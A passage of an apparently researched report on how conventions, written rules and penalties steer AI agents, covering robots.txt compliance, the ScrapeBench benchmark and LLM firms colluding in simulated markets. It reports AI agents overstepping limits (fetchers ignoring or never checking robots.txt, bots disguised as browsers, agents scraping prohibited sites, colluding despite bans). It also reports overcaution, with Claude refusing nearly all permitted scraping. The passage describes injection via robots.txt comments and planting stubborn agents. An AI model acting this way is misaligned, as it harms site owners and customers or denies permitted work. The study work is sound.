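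To test whether the effect would last, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with untrained agents once teams were cooperating steadily. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had three. Both rates are still far above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed. But that comparison is biased in the seeds' favor, because the researchers removed them only from teams where they had already succeeded. The new agents could also see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been following those results rather than the argument for cooperating. Cooperation lasted best in stories about pandemics or AI safety, which supply a moral reason to cooperate, and faded faster when the game was described only by its payoffs.

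The effect also depended heavily on the setting. In a story about a trade war, one seed raised cooperation only from 32% to 36% in a team of five, but from 40% to 98% in a team of ten. Teams of Llama agents were easy to persuade, and teams of Mistral agents less so.

A more serious limit for the haulier is that the seed was persuading its own teammates, who win or lose points together. A retailer's agent would have to persuade a rival with a different principal. Two further tests come closer to that situation, and their effects were smaller. In a public goods game without a team vote, one seed raised the untrained agents' average contribution from 58.5 to 65.8, and four raised it to 73.4. The other test was Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents survive by trading in pairs and can cheat each other. When 40% of the agents were seeds, untrained agents traded with each other no more successfully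 than before. At 50%, their success rate over the whole run rose only from 34.8% to 38.2%, though it was much higher late in the run. (The paper's headline figure for Sugarscape, 91.5% of trades completed instead of 21.6%, compares a population in which every agent had the training with one in which none did, so it doesn't measure spread.)

### What a designer can do

A haulier that wants its customers to use pallets should start before they have settled on anything else. An agent with an empty record has no earlier convention to give up, and in a small group the first few matches can decide which convention the group adopts. In a large group, the models' collective preference may override an early lead, so the haulier should test several equally good conventions on a simulated group with a realistic size and mix of models, and promote one that the agents tend to keep.

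It should also make the convention visible. In the naming game, each agent learns only from its own partners, and Passaro and colleagues found that agreement took up to twelve times longer in sparse networks. A public list of recent swaps, with their units, would let every agent learn from every swap. Nobody has tested such a list in these experiments, but the expected benefit follows from how the agents learn. Publishing a standard for the messages also makes a convention visible, provided the agents read and follow it.

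A few agents committed to a convention can finish spreading it, especially from well-connected positions. The haulier is the best connected because it deals with every customer. If its agent always quotes in pallets, even to customers that write in metres, each customer will meet the convention regularly. Commitment lowers an agent's score at first, because each mismatch earns 150 points less than a match, so it makes sense for the haulier to take that loss itself.

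Committed followers are much less effective against hoarding, because hoarding becomes more profitable as more agents book modestly. With pallets, each agent converted gives the others a better reason to switch. A seed agent might still persuade some agents to book modestly, as in the public goods game, but a payoff maximiser would take advantage of them.

The same methods can establish a bad convention. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A harmful convention can also sustain itself, as a useful one does. If most agents pad their bookings by a quarter, the haulier may start to cut every booking by a fifth, and then an honest agent comes up short until it pads its bookings too. Passaro and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause a change like this just by placing a few stubborn agents where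 many others will meet them, without hacking any agent or forging any message. A haulier should therefore watch which agents deal with the most partners and check whether any of them never adapts to the others, while remembering that its own agent will fit that description.

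## Do software agents follow voluntary machine-readable conventions?

The longest-running real-world attempt to steer software without enforcement is a voluntary rule that the web has relied on since 1994. That year Martijn Koster, a webmaster, proposed a way for site owners to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that follow links from page to page, often to build a search engine's index. *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts that they had been overwhelming Koster's own site. Search engines adopted his proposal, and it served as an informal standard for more than twenty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309.

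### What robots.txt does

A site owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. The haulier's file might contain these three lines:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /bookings/
Allow: /bookings/terms.html
```

*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) sets out how a crawler should read a site's robots.txt file. ExampleBot requests the file, finds the group of lines under its own name and checks each address against the rules there before fetching it. A crawler that doesn't find its name uses the group marked with an asterisk or, if there isn't one, may go anywhere. When two rules match an address, the longer one applies, so ExampleBot may read the terms but nothing else under /bookings/. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may read the whole site. If the server fails when asked for the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

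A robots.txt file blocks nothing, because the server still delivers a disallowed page to any program that requests it. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tell sites that need protection to use a security measure such as a login. Listing a private address in robots.txt makes it easier to find, since anyone can read the file.

The file's name and format are a convention, but obeying the file is a norm, because a crawler often gains by reading content the site's owner would rather withhold.

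### Who obeys

AI companies gave site owners a new reason to write robots.txt rules. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 websites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, by July 2025. Zyte, which sells web scraping services, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of popular sites disallow AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% disallow all bots.

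Early checks on the large AI companies were fairly reassuring. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl followed the files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some used false names.

Later figures look much worse. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that 3.3% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites TollBit figures for the last quarter of 2025 of 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when needed to answer a ChatGPT user's question. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots, so it has an interest in the problem.

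These figures don't show that bots became less obedient, because the share of requests that break a rule also rises when sites disallow more pages. For example, a bot that never opens robots.txt will break a rule with 5% of its requests when sites disallow 5% of the pages it wants, and with 30% when they disallow 30%.

The counts also favour little-known bots, because few sites disallow them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers on European sites reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that had listed it, but only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a newer bot's low count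 may show only that few sites have written a rule for it.

In a controlled test reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites and asked AI services questions about their pages. Each page address carried a tag that showed which service had requested it. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested it. As far as the researchers could tell, xAI's fetcher didn't either. It identified itself as an ordinary browser and typically sent six requests per question.

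Both test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so the experiment shows which programs check the rules but not whether they would obey a ban. Still, a fetcher that never checks the rules can obey a ban only if another program at the same company relays the ban to it.

None of the tested services acted on a Retry-After notice, which an overloaded server can send to specify how long visitors should wait before trying again. Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one server error, which still spared the server repeat requests, while OpenAI's sent three to eight requests. When a page redirected visitors in a circle, xAI's fetcher followed at least 57 redirects.

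### Does a page fetched for one person count as crawling?

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each fetch. OpenAI removed a statement about compliance from its documentation in December 2025, according to PPC Land. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

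The same disagreement was behind a public dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity in August 2025. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, accused Perplexity of disguising a crawler as an ordinary browser to read sites that had disallowed it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant reading a page for a user is not a crawler.

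RFC 9309 leaves unclear whether a fetcher that loads a page at a user's request counts as a crawler. It describes crawlers as automated clients and gives search engines as the example, but its example of a client in general is a browser. Such a fetcher is automated like a crawler, but like a browser, it loads a particular page because somebody wants it.

A person who asks an assistant usually sees only the answer, not the page it came from or any advertisements there. This weakens the operators' best argument for ignoring robots.txt, which is that the person could have opened the page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check the file. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment for agents' access, cites a Pew Research Center study of Google searches that produced an AI summary, in which users clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits.

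Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept fetched pages and used them to answer questions from other accounts. This further weakens the operators' claim to be acting for one person, because they are building a store of pages for many users, much as a search engine does. The claim is more convincing when an agent uses a page once and discards it.

Even then, the load on the server doesn't depend on who wanted the page. If 40 retailers' agents each check the haulier's free slots once a minute, the haulier gets 2,400 requests an hour. Koster had the same problem in 1994, although here each request serves a single firm.

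### When a language model reads the rules

A conventional crawler applies robots.txt by comparing strings, so the same file and address always give the same result. A language model can also interpret rules that a conventional crawler can't, such as a site's terms of service, but whether it follows them depends on everything else in its prompt. A developer also can't trace the model's reasoning step by step, which Bădică and colleagues note was possible with older rule-based systems.

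In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents running on six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping and 269 that don't. An agent complied if it left a prohibited page alone. The table gives compliance rates for three of their eight prompts. The first contained only an instruction to scrape the page. The second added the text of the site's robots.txt and terms, with a warning that the agent was legally required to comply. The third included an instruction to ignore both.

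| Model | Bare instruction | Rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that banned it, but under the same prompt it also refused 98.5% of the sites that had no ban. The words "ignore the terms" seem to have made it refuse nearly everything rather than follow the bans carefully. Asking the agents to comply, without giving them the text of the rules, raised compliance only to 40.1% for Claude and 26.8% for Gemini. Human participants complied about as often as the agents did, but they refused permitted scraping much more often.

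The benchmark is stricter than a test of robots.txt compliance alone. For 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the ban appears only in the terms of service, which a conventional crawler doesn't read. An agent that obeyed every robots.txt ban and nothing else would therefore score 37%. Imperial and colleagues also count a robots.txt file as a ban if it disallows an AI crawler by name, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, though under RFC 9309 that rule wouldn't apply to an agent with another name. These two points don't account for the agents that scored near zero.

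Claude did badly with a bare instruction, yet Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, nearly always had a recent copy of robots.txt. The two studies measured different things, but the most likely explanation is that ordinary software handles the check for Claude-User, whereas the agents in the benchmark had a general-purpose fetching tool and had to decide whether to check the file. A retailer that wants its agent to respect robots.txt should build the check into the tool, where the model can't skip it, and leave the model only the rules that need interpretation.

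When the prompt included the rules, Claude's rate of fetching robots.txt fell from 100% to 1.6%, so it would have missed any later change to them. RFC 9309 advises crawlers not to use a copy more than 24 hours old.

Crawlers discard anything after a # sign in robots.txt as a comment, but a model that reads the whole file also reads the comments. A site could use a comment to tell visiting agents to recommend its products. Koster and colleagues tell programmers to treat the file as untrusted content, and that advice matters more for a model, which can follow instructions in English.

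### Newer files, signatures and protocols

robots.txt can refuse a visit, but it can't state what a visitor may do with a page after reading it. An IETF working group has been drafting a common vocabulary for such preferences, so that a site could, for example, accept search indexing and refuse AI training. Cloudflare introduced a signal of its own in July 2026. As PPC Land describes it, the signal has three levels: use the page once and store nothing, index and quote it with a link back, or summarise and reproduce it in full. Cloudflare adds the middle level to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. A bot that abuses the signal loses its "verified" status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default.

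Another file, llms.txt, gives language models a short guide to a site's most useful pages. It prohibits nothing, so an agent can overlook it but can't violate it. Agents mostly do overlook it; PPC Land reports that adoption grew 8.8-fold but that 97% of the files received no requests from AI bots. *terms.txt* describes both llms.txt and ai.txt, a similar file, as declarations with no backing.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a stricter file, agents.txt, with separate terms for personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers. Servers would automatically apply the terms that match what each visitor declares about itself. The sample file includes a group for malicious bots, but such bots are unlikely to declare themselves.

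Machine-readable conventions need a reliable way to identify who is making a request, but a bot can send a false name. With Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, the operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs its bots' requests with a matching secret key. A site can then confirm who sent a request, but not whether the bot will follow the site's rules. A forged signature fails the check, but a bot can leave the signature out and pose as a person. TollBit found that requests from Perplexity's Comet browser appear to come from the user's own computer and carry Chrome's name, so a site can't distinguish the agent from its user.

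Agent protocols mostly standardise messages. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe their skills and exchange tasks. The format needs no enforcement because a badly formatted message fails. But a correctly formatted message can still be false, and neither protocol requires agents to bargain honestly or to leave scarce resources, such as lorry slots, for others.

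### Preventing violations or punishing them

Researchers worked on these problems long before language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the work back to social laws, which Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described in 1995. A social law is a restriction that a designer imposes on all agents to rule out bad outcomes, while leaving each agent free to decide everything else. For example, a designer might require all robots in a warehouse to keep to the right. This works because the designer controls every robot, but no one controls every agent on the web.

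Electronic institutions are better suited to agents with different makers. This software mediates between agents and defines their roles, the messages each role may send and the order of events, regardless of how the agents work internally. An institution can apply a rule through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when an auction system doesn't accept bids after closing time. Enforcement leaves violations possible, then detects and punishes them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use enforcement, with a published graph of rules and penalties. Enforcement depends on somebody noticing violations, and these researchers call monitoring a persistent bottleneck.

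robots.txt does neither, but the web around it is adding both. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its network. That is regimentation, and because it takes away a move that the agents had before, it belongs with mechanism design. It also shuts out agents that would have behaved well. Courts can supply enforcement: *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) states that robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

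### When a voluntary rule holds

Suppose an operator gains *g* by reading a disallowed page. With probability *p* somebody notices and traces the request to the operator, which then loses *L* in reputation or access. Obeying is the better choice when

*g* < *pL*

A training crawler loses little by obeying robots.txt, because one missing site hardly changes an enormous collection of text, but a fetcher that obeys may be unable to retrieve the particular page its user asked about. This probably explains why OpenAI documents that its search crawler obeys robots.txt while claiming an exception for its fetcher, ChatGPT-User.

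A bot is easier to detect if it identifies itself. A publisher can't easily hold xAI to a convention while its fetcher looks like thousands of ordinary browsers. Current statistics even give operators a reason to disguise their bots, since TollBit's counts include only bots that identify themselves.

An operator has reason to protect its agent's reputation only if others act on what they learn about the agent. Cloudflare's power to withdraw a bot's verified status matters because so many sites use its network. The parties also have to agree on what counts as a violation. ChatGPT-User is easy to identify, but OpenAI has said that robots.txt rules may not apply to it, so a publisher that finds it on a disallowed page can't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

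Crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt for years, but this is weak evidence that norms alone steered them, because their operators may also have wanted to protect their reputations. Anthropic's fetcher checks the file even though its largest rivals claim an exception for theirs, but Anthropic may value its reputation with publishers more than they do.

Site owners who block AI crawlers can also lose traffic. PPC Land cites a Rutgers and Wharton study that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt.

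The haulier can use the inequality when it writes its rules. A retailer's agent has a strong reason to ignore a ban on visiting the page that lists free slots. If the haulier instead asks agents to check the page no more than once every ten minutes, and notifies them whenever a slot opens up, they gain almost nothing by checking more often. The haulier can also require signed requests and show all its customers how often each firm's agent checks.

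## How do written norms compare with changed incentives?

The haulier could ban hoarding in its terms, with or without a fine. Few experiments have tried both approaches on the same agents. The most direct comparison comes from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who ran the same market with no rule, with a written ban on collusion, and with monitored rules that carry penalties.

### Two firms that can divide a market

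Their market follows a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Two firms, each run by a language agent, decide every round how much of two products to make, and the price of a product falls as its total output rises. Each agent sees up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and keeps notes for itself, but it can't send messages to its rival. The design copies a 2024 study by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, in which such agents learned to divide the market, each taking one product.

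Dividing the market raises both firms' profits in that study. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while Firm 2's costs are reversed. Each product sells for 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* is the two firms' combined output of that product. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other makes, it produces about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

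Either firm could then earn another $200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product, which would cost the rival $600, so the two firms also face a social dilemma. But their customers pay more when they cooperate, so here the norm is meant to stop agents from cooperating. As with hoarding, obeying the norm means giving up profit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's sales are, compared with the competitive outcome. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example, this sum is about 0.54 under competition and 1 when each product has a single seller. This 86% increase is above the 80% threshold for tier 4, or severe collusion.

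The three regimes differed only in one block of the prompt and in what happened after each round:

- With no rule, the block was absent.
- With the written ban, it prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market by product and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that regulators might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.
- With enforced rules, a program checked the firms' output every round and could warn, fine or suspend them. The block gave each firm's current status and advice on how to regain good standing.

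### What a governance graph is

The enforced rules were written as a governance graph, a public file that software can execute directly. It lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, the evidence that triggers each move and the penalty that follows. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, then fined, then suspended. It can also return to active, because warnings expire and firms can earn credits by competing properly for two rounds in a row.

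One program checks for signs of collusion by applying fixed thresholds, without a language model. A second carries out only the moves the graph permits and logs each one. A warning costs nothing. Fines start at 35% of the round's profits and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm can't produce for several rounds.

Each rule in the graph specifies whom it applies to, what conduct it covers, whether that conduct is required, permitted or forbidden, when the rule applies, and the consequence of breaking it. For example, the haulier could write that a customer must not book more than its forecast, and that a customer whose bookings exceed the forecast two weeks running moves from "active" to "warned". The written ban on collusion had most of these parts but specified no consequence for breaking it.

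Each figure below is an average collusion tier, except those in the last row. The researchers ran each of the six configurations 15 times per regime, for 90 runs per regime.

| Models running the two firms | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
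| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All configurations | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, but it seems to have helped Grok and made GPT-5 Mini worse. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so chance could account for part of both changes. Enforcement lowered the tier in every configuration, including those where the two firms used different models.

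### How large a penalty has to be

In a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, the same team (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the approach relies on penalties. They expect capable models to treat natural-language rules as non-binding when the rules conflict with a goal. They therefore argue that designers should ask which environment makes compliance an agent's best response, whatever the agent values.

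For the market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is what a firm gains per round by colluding. The inequality that decides whether a crawler's operator obeys robots.txt has the same form.

In the example, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = $356. A first fine of 35% takes $630 from a firm that earns $1,800, so it deters collusion only if *p* is at least 0.56. A 75% fine takes $1,350 and deters collusion once *p* reaches 0.26. The haulier's fine of 6 is enough if detection is certain, but if detection catches only 80% of hoarders, the fine has to be at least 5/0.8 = 6.25.

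The formula compares the sanction with the gain from a single round, so it is too lenient if detection takes longer than one round. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and the first step was only a warning. Four rounds of undisturbed collusion would be worth about $1,420 to each firm, more than twice the first fine.

The penalties also did not fully deter the agents. The program imposed 427 fines over the 90 runs, and 81 of the runs included at least one warning or penalty. An agent that had worked out the condition and found the penalties large enough to deter it would have avoided most of them. Some agents may have changed their behavior only after losing money, and others kept paying.

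### Does the comparison show that written norms don't work?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compared one text with a package of measures.

The prompt told every agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The ban repeated this goal, telling firms to choose the quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit" while competing independently. An agent that read both could reasonably treat profit as the main instruction and the ban as a constraint of unclear importance. Real firms will often give their agents the same goal, so the setting isn't artificial, but it doesn't test how agents behave when their principals tell them to put the rule first.

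The researchers also tried only one wording of the ban, whereas they adjusted the enforced regime in pilot runs before the main experiment, so a different text might have done better. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) compared several rules for an agent that had to pass on a confidential file. The agent could use a specialist in its own organisation or a more rewarding one outside, which required approval. With no rule, it broke the restriction in 12.0% of 384 episodes. A brief rule reduced this to 7.0%. A detailed rule stating that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction reduced it to zero, the same result as the best of the software guards.

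Abdullah X's test shows that the failure of one short text is weak evidence against written rules in general. It doesn't overturn the Cournot result, though, because agents gave up only one point by obeying, earning 9 for an approved transfer outside instead of 10 for a forbidden one.

The enforced regime changed more than the payoffs. Every round, firms received notices about what the program was monitoring, where they and their rival stood, and how to recover, including advice to "diversify across commodities". That advice alone could have lowered the collusion tier, because the tier measures specialisation. The program and the tier also used the same kinds of measure, so a firm that learned to satisfy the program would automatically score better.

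It is less clear whether customers gained. Average total profits fell from $79,829 with no rule to $66,815 with enforcement, but fines account for part of that drop. The tier doesn't directly measure whether the firms held back output to raise prices, which the written ban also prohibited.

Two more regimes would separate these effects. One would keep the notices and remove the fines, and the other would impose the fines without explanation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a pilot test that varied how prominent the fines were, among other things, but they don't report its results. Without the two extra regimes, the experiment shows that monitoring, advice and penalties together worked better than one unenforced text, but not how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

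### Incentives for agents that care only about their own points

Tewolde and colleagues tested several mechanisms without any moral instruction. They told agents running on six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and tried every combination of models. They rescaled the payoffs so that agents earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

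| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Each agent proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator, all of them voted, and the software carried out the winning proposal if the agents accepted it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

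The last column shows what might happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models, then simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more than average gained share. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated the more cooperative models and pushed the score even closer to zero. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, it eliminated the models that cooperated badly, and cooperation became almost complete.

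This result is central to their case against relying on moral instructions. A rival's agent may never receive such instructions. Agents that follow them in single-shot dilemmas also earn less than agents that defect, so users and developers who optimise for results will tend to drop the instructions. When a mechanism makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, optimising for results favours cooperative agents instead.

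The argument about the pressure is convincing, but the benchmark includes no written norms, so it ranks mechanisms only against one another. Its contracts also operate under ideal conditions, in which the software detects every action, payments always go through, and points are worth the same to everyone.

Norms can still help after incentives change. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism in the table can support cooperation among purely selfish agents, though they prove a weaker version for reputation records limited to a partner's own conduct. But universal defection also remains stable under every mechanism. Agents therefore still need a shared expectation about which outcome to aim for, and a convention can supply it.

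The low scores for reputation suggest the same thing. Agents could look up what a partner had done, but nobody had given them a common standard for judging it. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Giving them more history made the results slightly worse, though the margins of error are wide. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing reputation systems that state a social norm explicitly.

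### What a contract can't see

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that incentives leave a loss that only the agents' own values can remove. It draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't cover everything that matters.

Suppose two retailers share a lorry, and each packs its own half. Packing carelessly saves a retailer 1 but does 3 worth of damage to the other's goods. If both are careful, each gets 5. If one is careless, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both are careless, each gets 3. The haulier's system records whether each retailer packed on time, but not how carefully.

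Suppose the haulier adds a bonus or fine *t* that depends on the record. The record is the same for careful and careless packing, so *t* is too. If its partner is careful, a retailer gets 5 + *t* by being careful and 6 + *t* by being careless. If its partner is careless, it gets 2 + *t* or 3 + *t* respectively. Being careless is better by 1 in both cases, whatever *t* is. Both retailers therefore pack carelessly and get 6 between them (before any bonus or fine), when they would have got 10 if both had packed carefully.

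Huang and colleagues model an agent with broader concerns as one that maximises

*u* + λ*W*

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of everyone's payoffs and λ is the weight it gives to that sum. A careful retailer with a careful partner now values the outcome at 5 + 10λ, while being careless is worth 6 + 8λ. Care is the better choice once λ exceeds 1/2. With a careless partner, the comparison is between 2 + 8λ and 3 + 6λ, which gives the same threshold. Two agents with a λ above 1/2 will therefore both pack carefully, even though the haulier can check nothing.

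The general theorem covers many situations, which a contract can sort only into broad groups. The contract has to apply one rule to each group, even where different actions would be best in different situations. The theorem assumes that under every available contract, selfish agents will fail to settle on the best joint outcome in some situations. They can at most equal the best outcome in the others, so their average result must be worse than the best possible. If the packing problem arises in one week in ten and everything else goes perfectly, the average loss is 0.4 a week.

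The result follows largely from the assumption, which already says that every contract fails somewhere. The more informative part of the argument gives conditions under which every contract does fail. One is that a harmful action leaves the same record as the right one, as in the packing example. Another is that the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty anyone can impose. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply when contracts can cover everything relevant.

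Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to this kind of theory in 1999. They argued that parties who can foresee their payoffs can write a contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing every physical detail, provided they can commit not to renegotiate it. Other economists doubt that real parties can make such a commitment. In the packing example, the haulier could inspect goods on delivery and charge for damage. The loss therefore depends on what somebody can record and prove, and better inspection would reduce it.

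### Selfish, unprompted and prosocial agents under contracts

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set of experiments, they extended the prisoner's dilemma so that each agent also chose a high or low level of effort, which contracts could not observe. Agents played with no contract, with one they had negotiated but knew nobody would enforce, or with one that software enforced. The prompt told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total. The rest received neither instruction. The table shows how often the game ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

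| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Told to maximise group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Written, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforcing contracts helped with the selfish agents but still left a large gap between them and the prosocial agents. The gap was only 16 percentage points, small enough to be chance, in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where contracts could cover every action. This fits the theory, since agents shirked mainly in actions the contract couldn't cover.

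The results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, because agents that followed an instruction to maximise the group's total were bound to do well on a measure of that total. The experiment shows that models can follow this instruction even when nobody can check their effort. It does not show why a retailer would give the instruction when its rival might not, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin the result.

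The middle column is more informative about written norms. Agents with neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without a contract. With a contract they knew was unenforced, they reached it almost nine times in ten, and enforcing the contract did not raise that rate. Among the selfish agents, the unenforced contract made a difference for only one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the other four never reached the best outcome.

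This suggests that the ban had a weak effect in the Cournot market because written rules seem to influence agents much less when the prompt also tells them to maximise their own payoff. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues' agents negotiated and approved their own agreement, while the firms in the Cournot market received a ban from outside and had many rounds in which to learn that ignoring it had no consequences.

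In a second set of experiments, agents fished a shared pond over several months. Moving from the least to the most prosocial group raised the total catch by about 120 units, while unenforced agreements raised it by about 30. Enforced agreements didn't raise it, and they lowered it by about 28 units when the fish grew back at a fixed rate. The agents had set catch limits far below what the pond could support and seldom revised them, and enforcement made these badly chosen rules harder to escape. With a fixed rate of regrowth, the agents could in principle have written the ideal contract, so the loss came from bad drafting and not from the limits in the theorem.

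Neither side has shown that its approach can replace the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed that a set of measures that includes penalties can restrain profit-seeking agents that ignore a short written ban, and Tewolde and colleagues showed that contracts and mediation can make cooperation rewarding when every action is visible. Huang and colleagues showed that selfish agents exploit whatever a contract leaves out. They claim that developers must therefore build agents to be prosocial, but their evidence comes from prompts, which leaves open whether training would do better.

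The haulier can choose between the two approaches for each duty. Bookings leave a record, so the haulier can fine hoarding and use the deterrence condition to set the fine. It can't easily record how carefully a retailer packs or whether a forecast is honest. For those duties it has to rely on norms, and their effect will depend heavily on whether each retailer has told its agent to maximise profit.

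## Should norms be written in the prompt or trained into the model?

Suppose a retailer wants its purchasing agent to book only the lorry slots the firm expects to need. It can put this in the agent's instructions as a prompted norm, meaning one stated in the text the model reads when it acts. Or it can choose a model that already behaves this way because of a trained-in norm, meaning one that training has built into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text.

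| | Prompted norm | Trained-in norm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can set it? | Anyone who writes text that the agent reads | Anyone who can train the model |
| Who can remove it? | Anyone who controls the prompt | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| How fast can it change? | Immediately | Only with a new version of the model |
| Does it carry over to new situations? | If the model recognises that the text applies | If the model learned the norm and not just the training examples |
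| Can others check that it is there? | Only if they can see the prompt | Only by testing how the model behaves |

A developer's customers can also train its models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning, or further training, of GPT-4o through OpenAI's customer service for this purpose. The same method produced both a moral agent and a purely self-interested one, so a retailer that dislikes a trained-in norm may be able to train it away. The retailer may not need to, because a prompt can override a disposition without removing it, as the instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff did in Huang and colleagues' contract experiments.

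### What one added line did in GovSim

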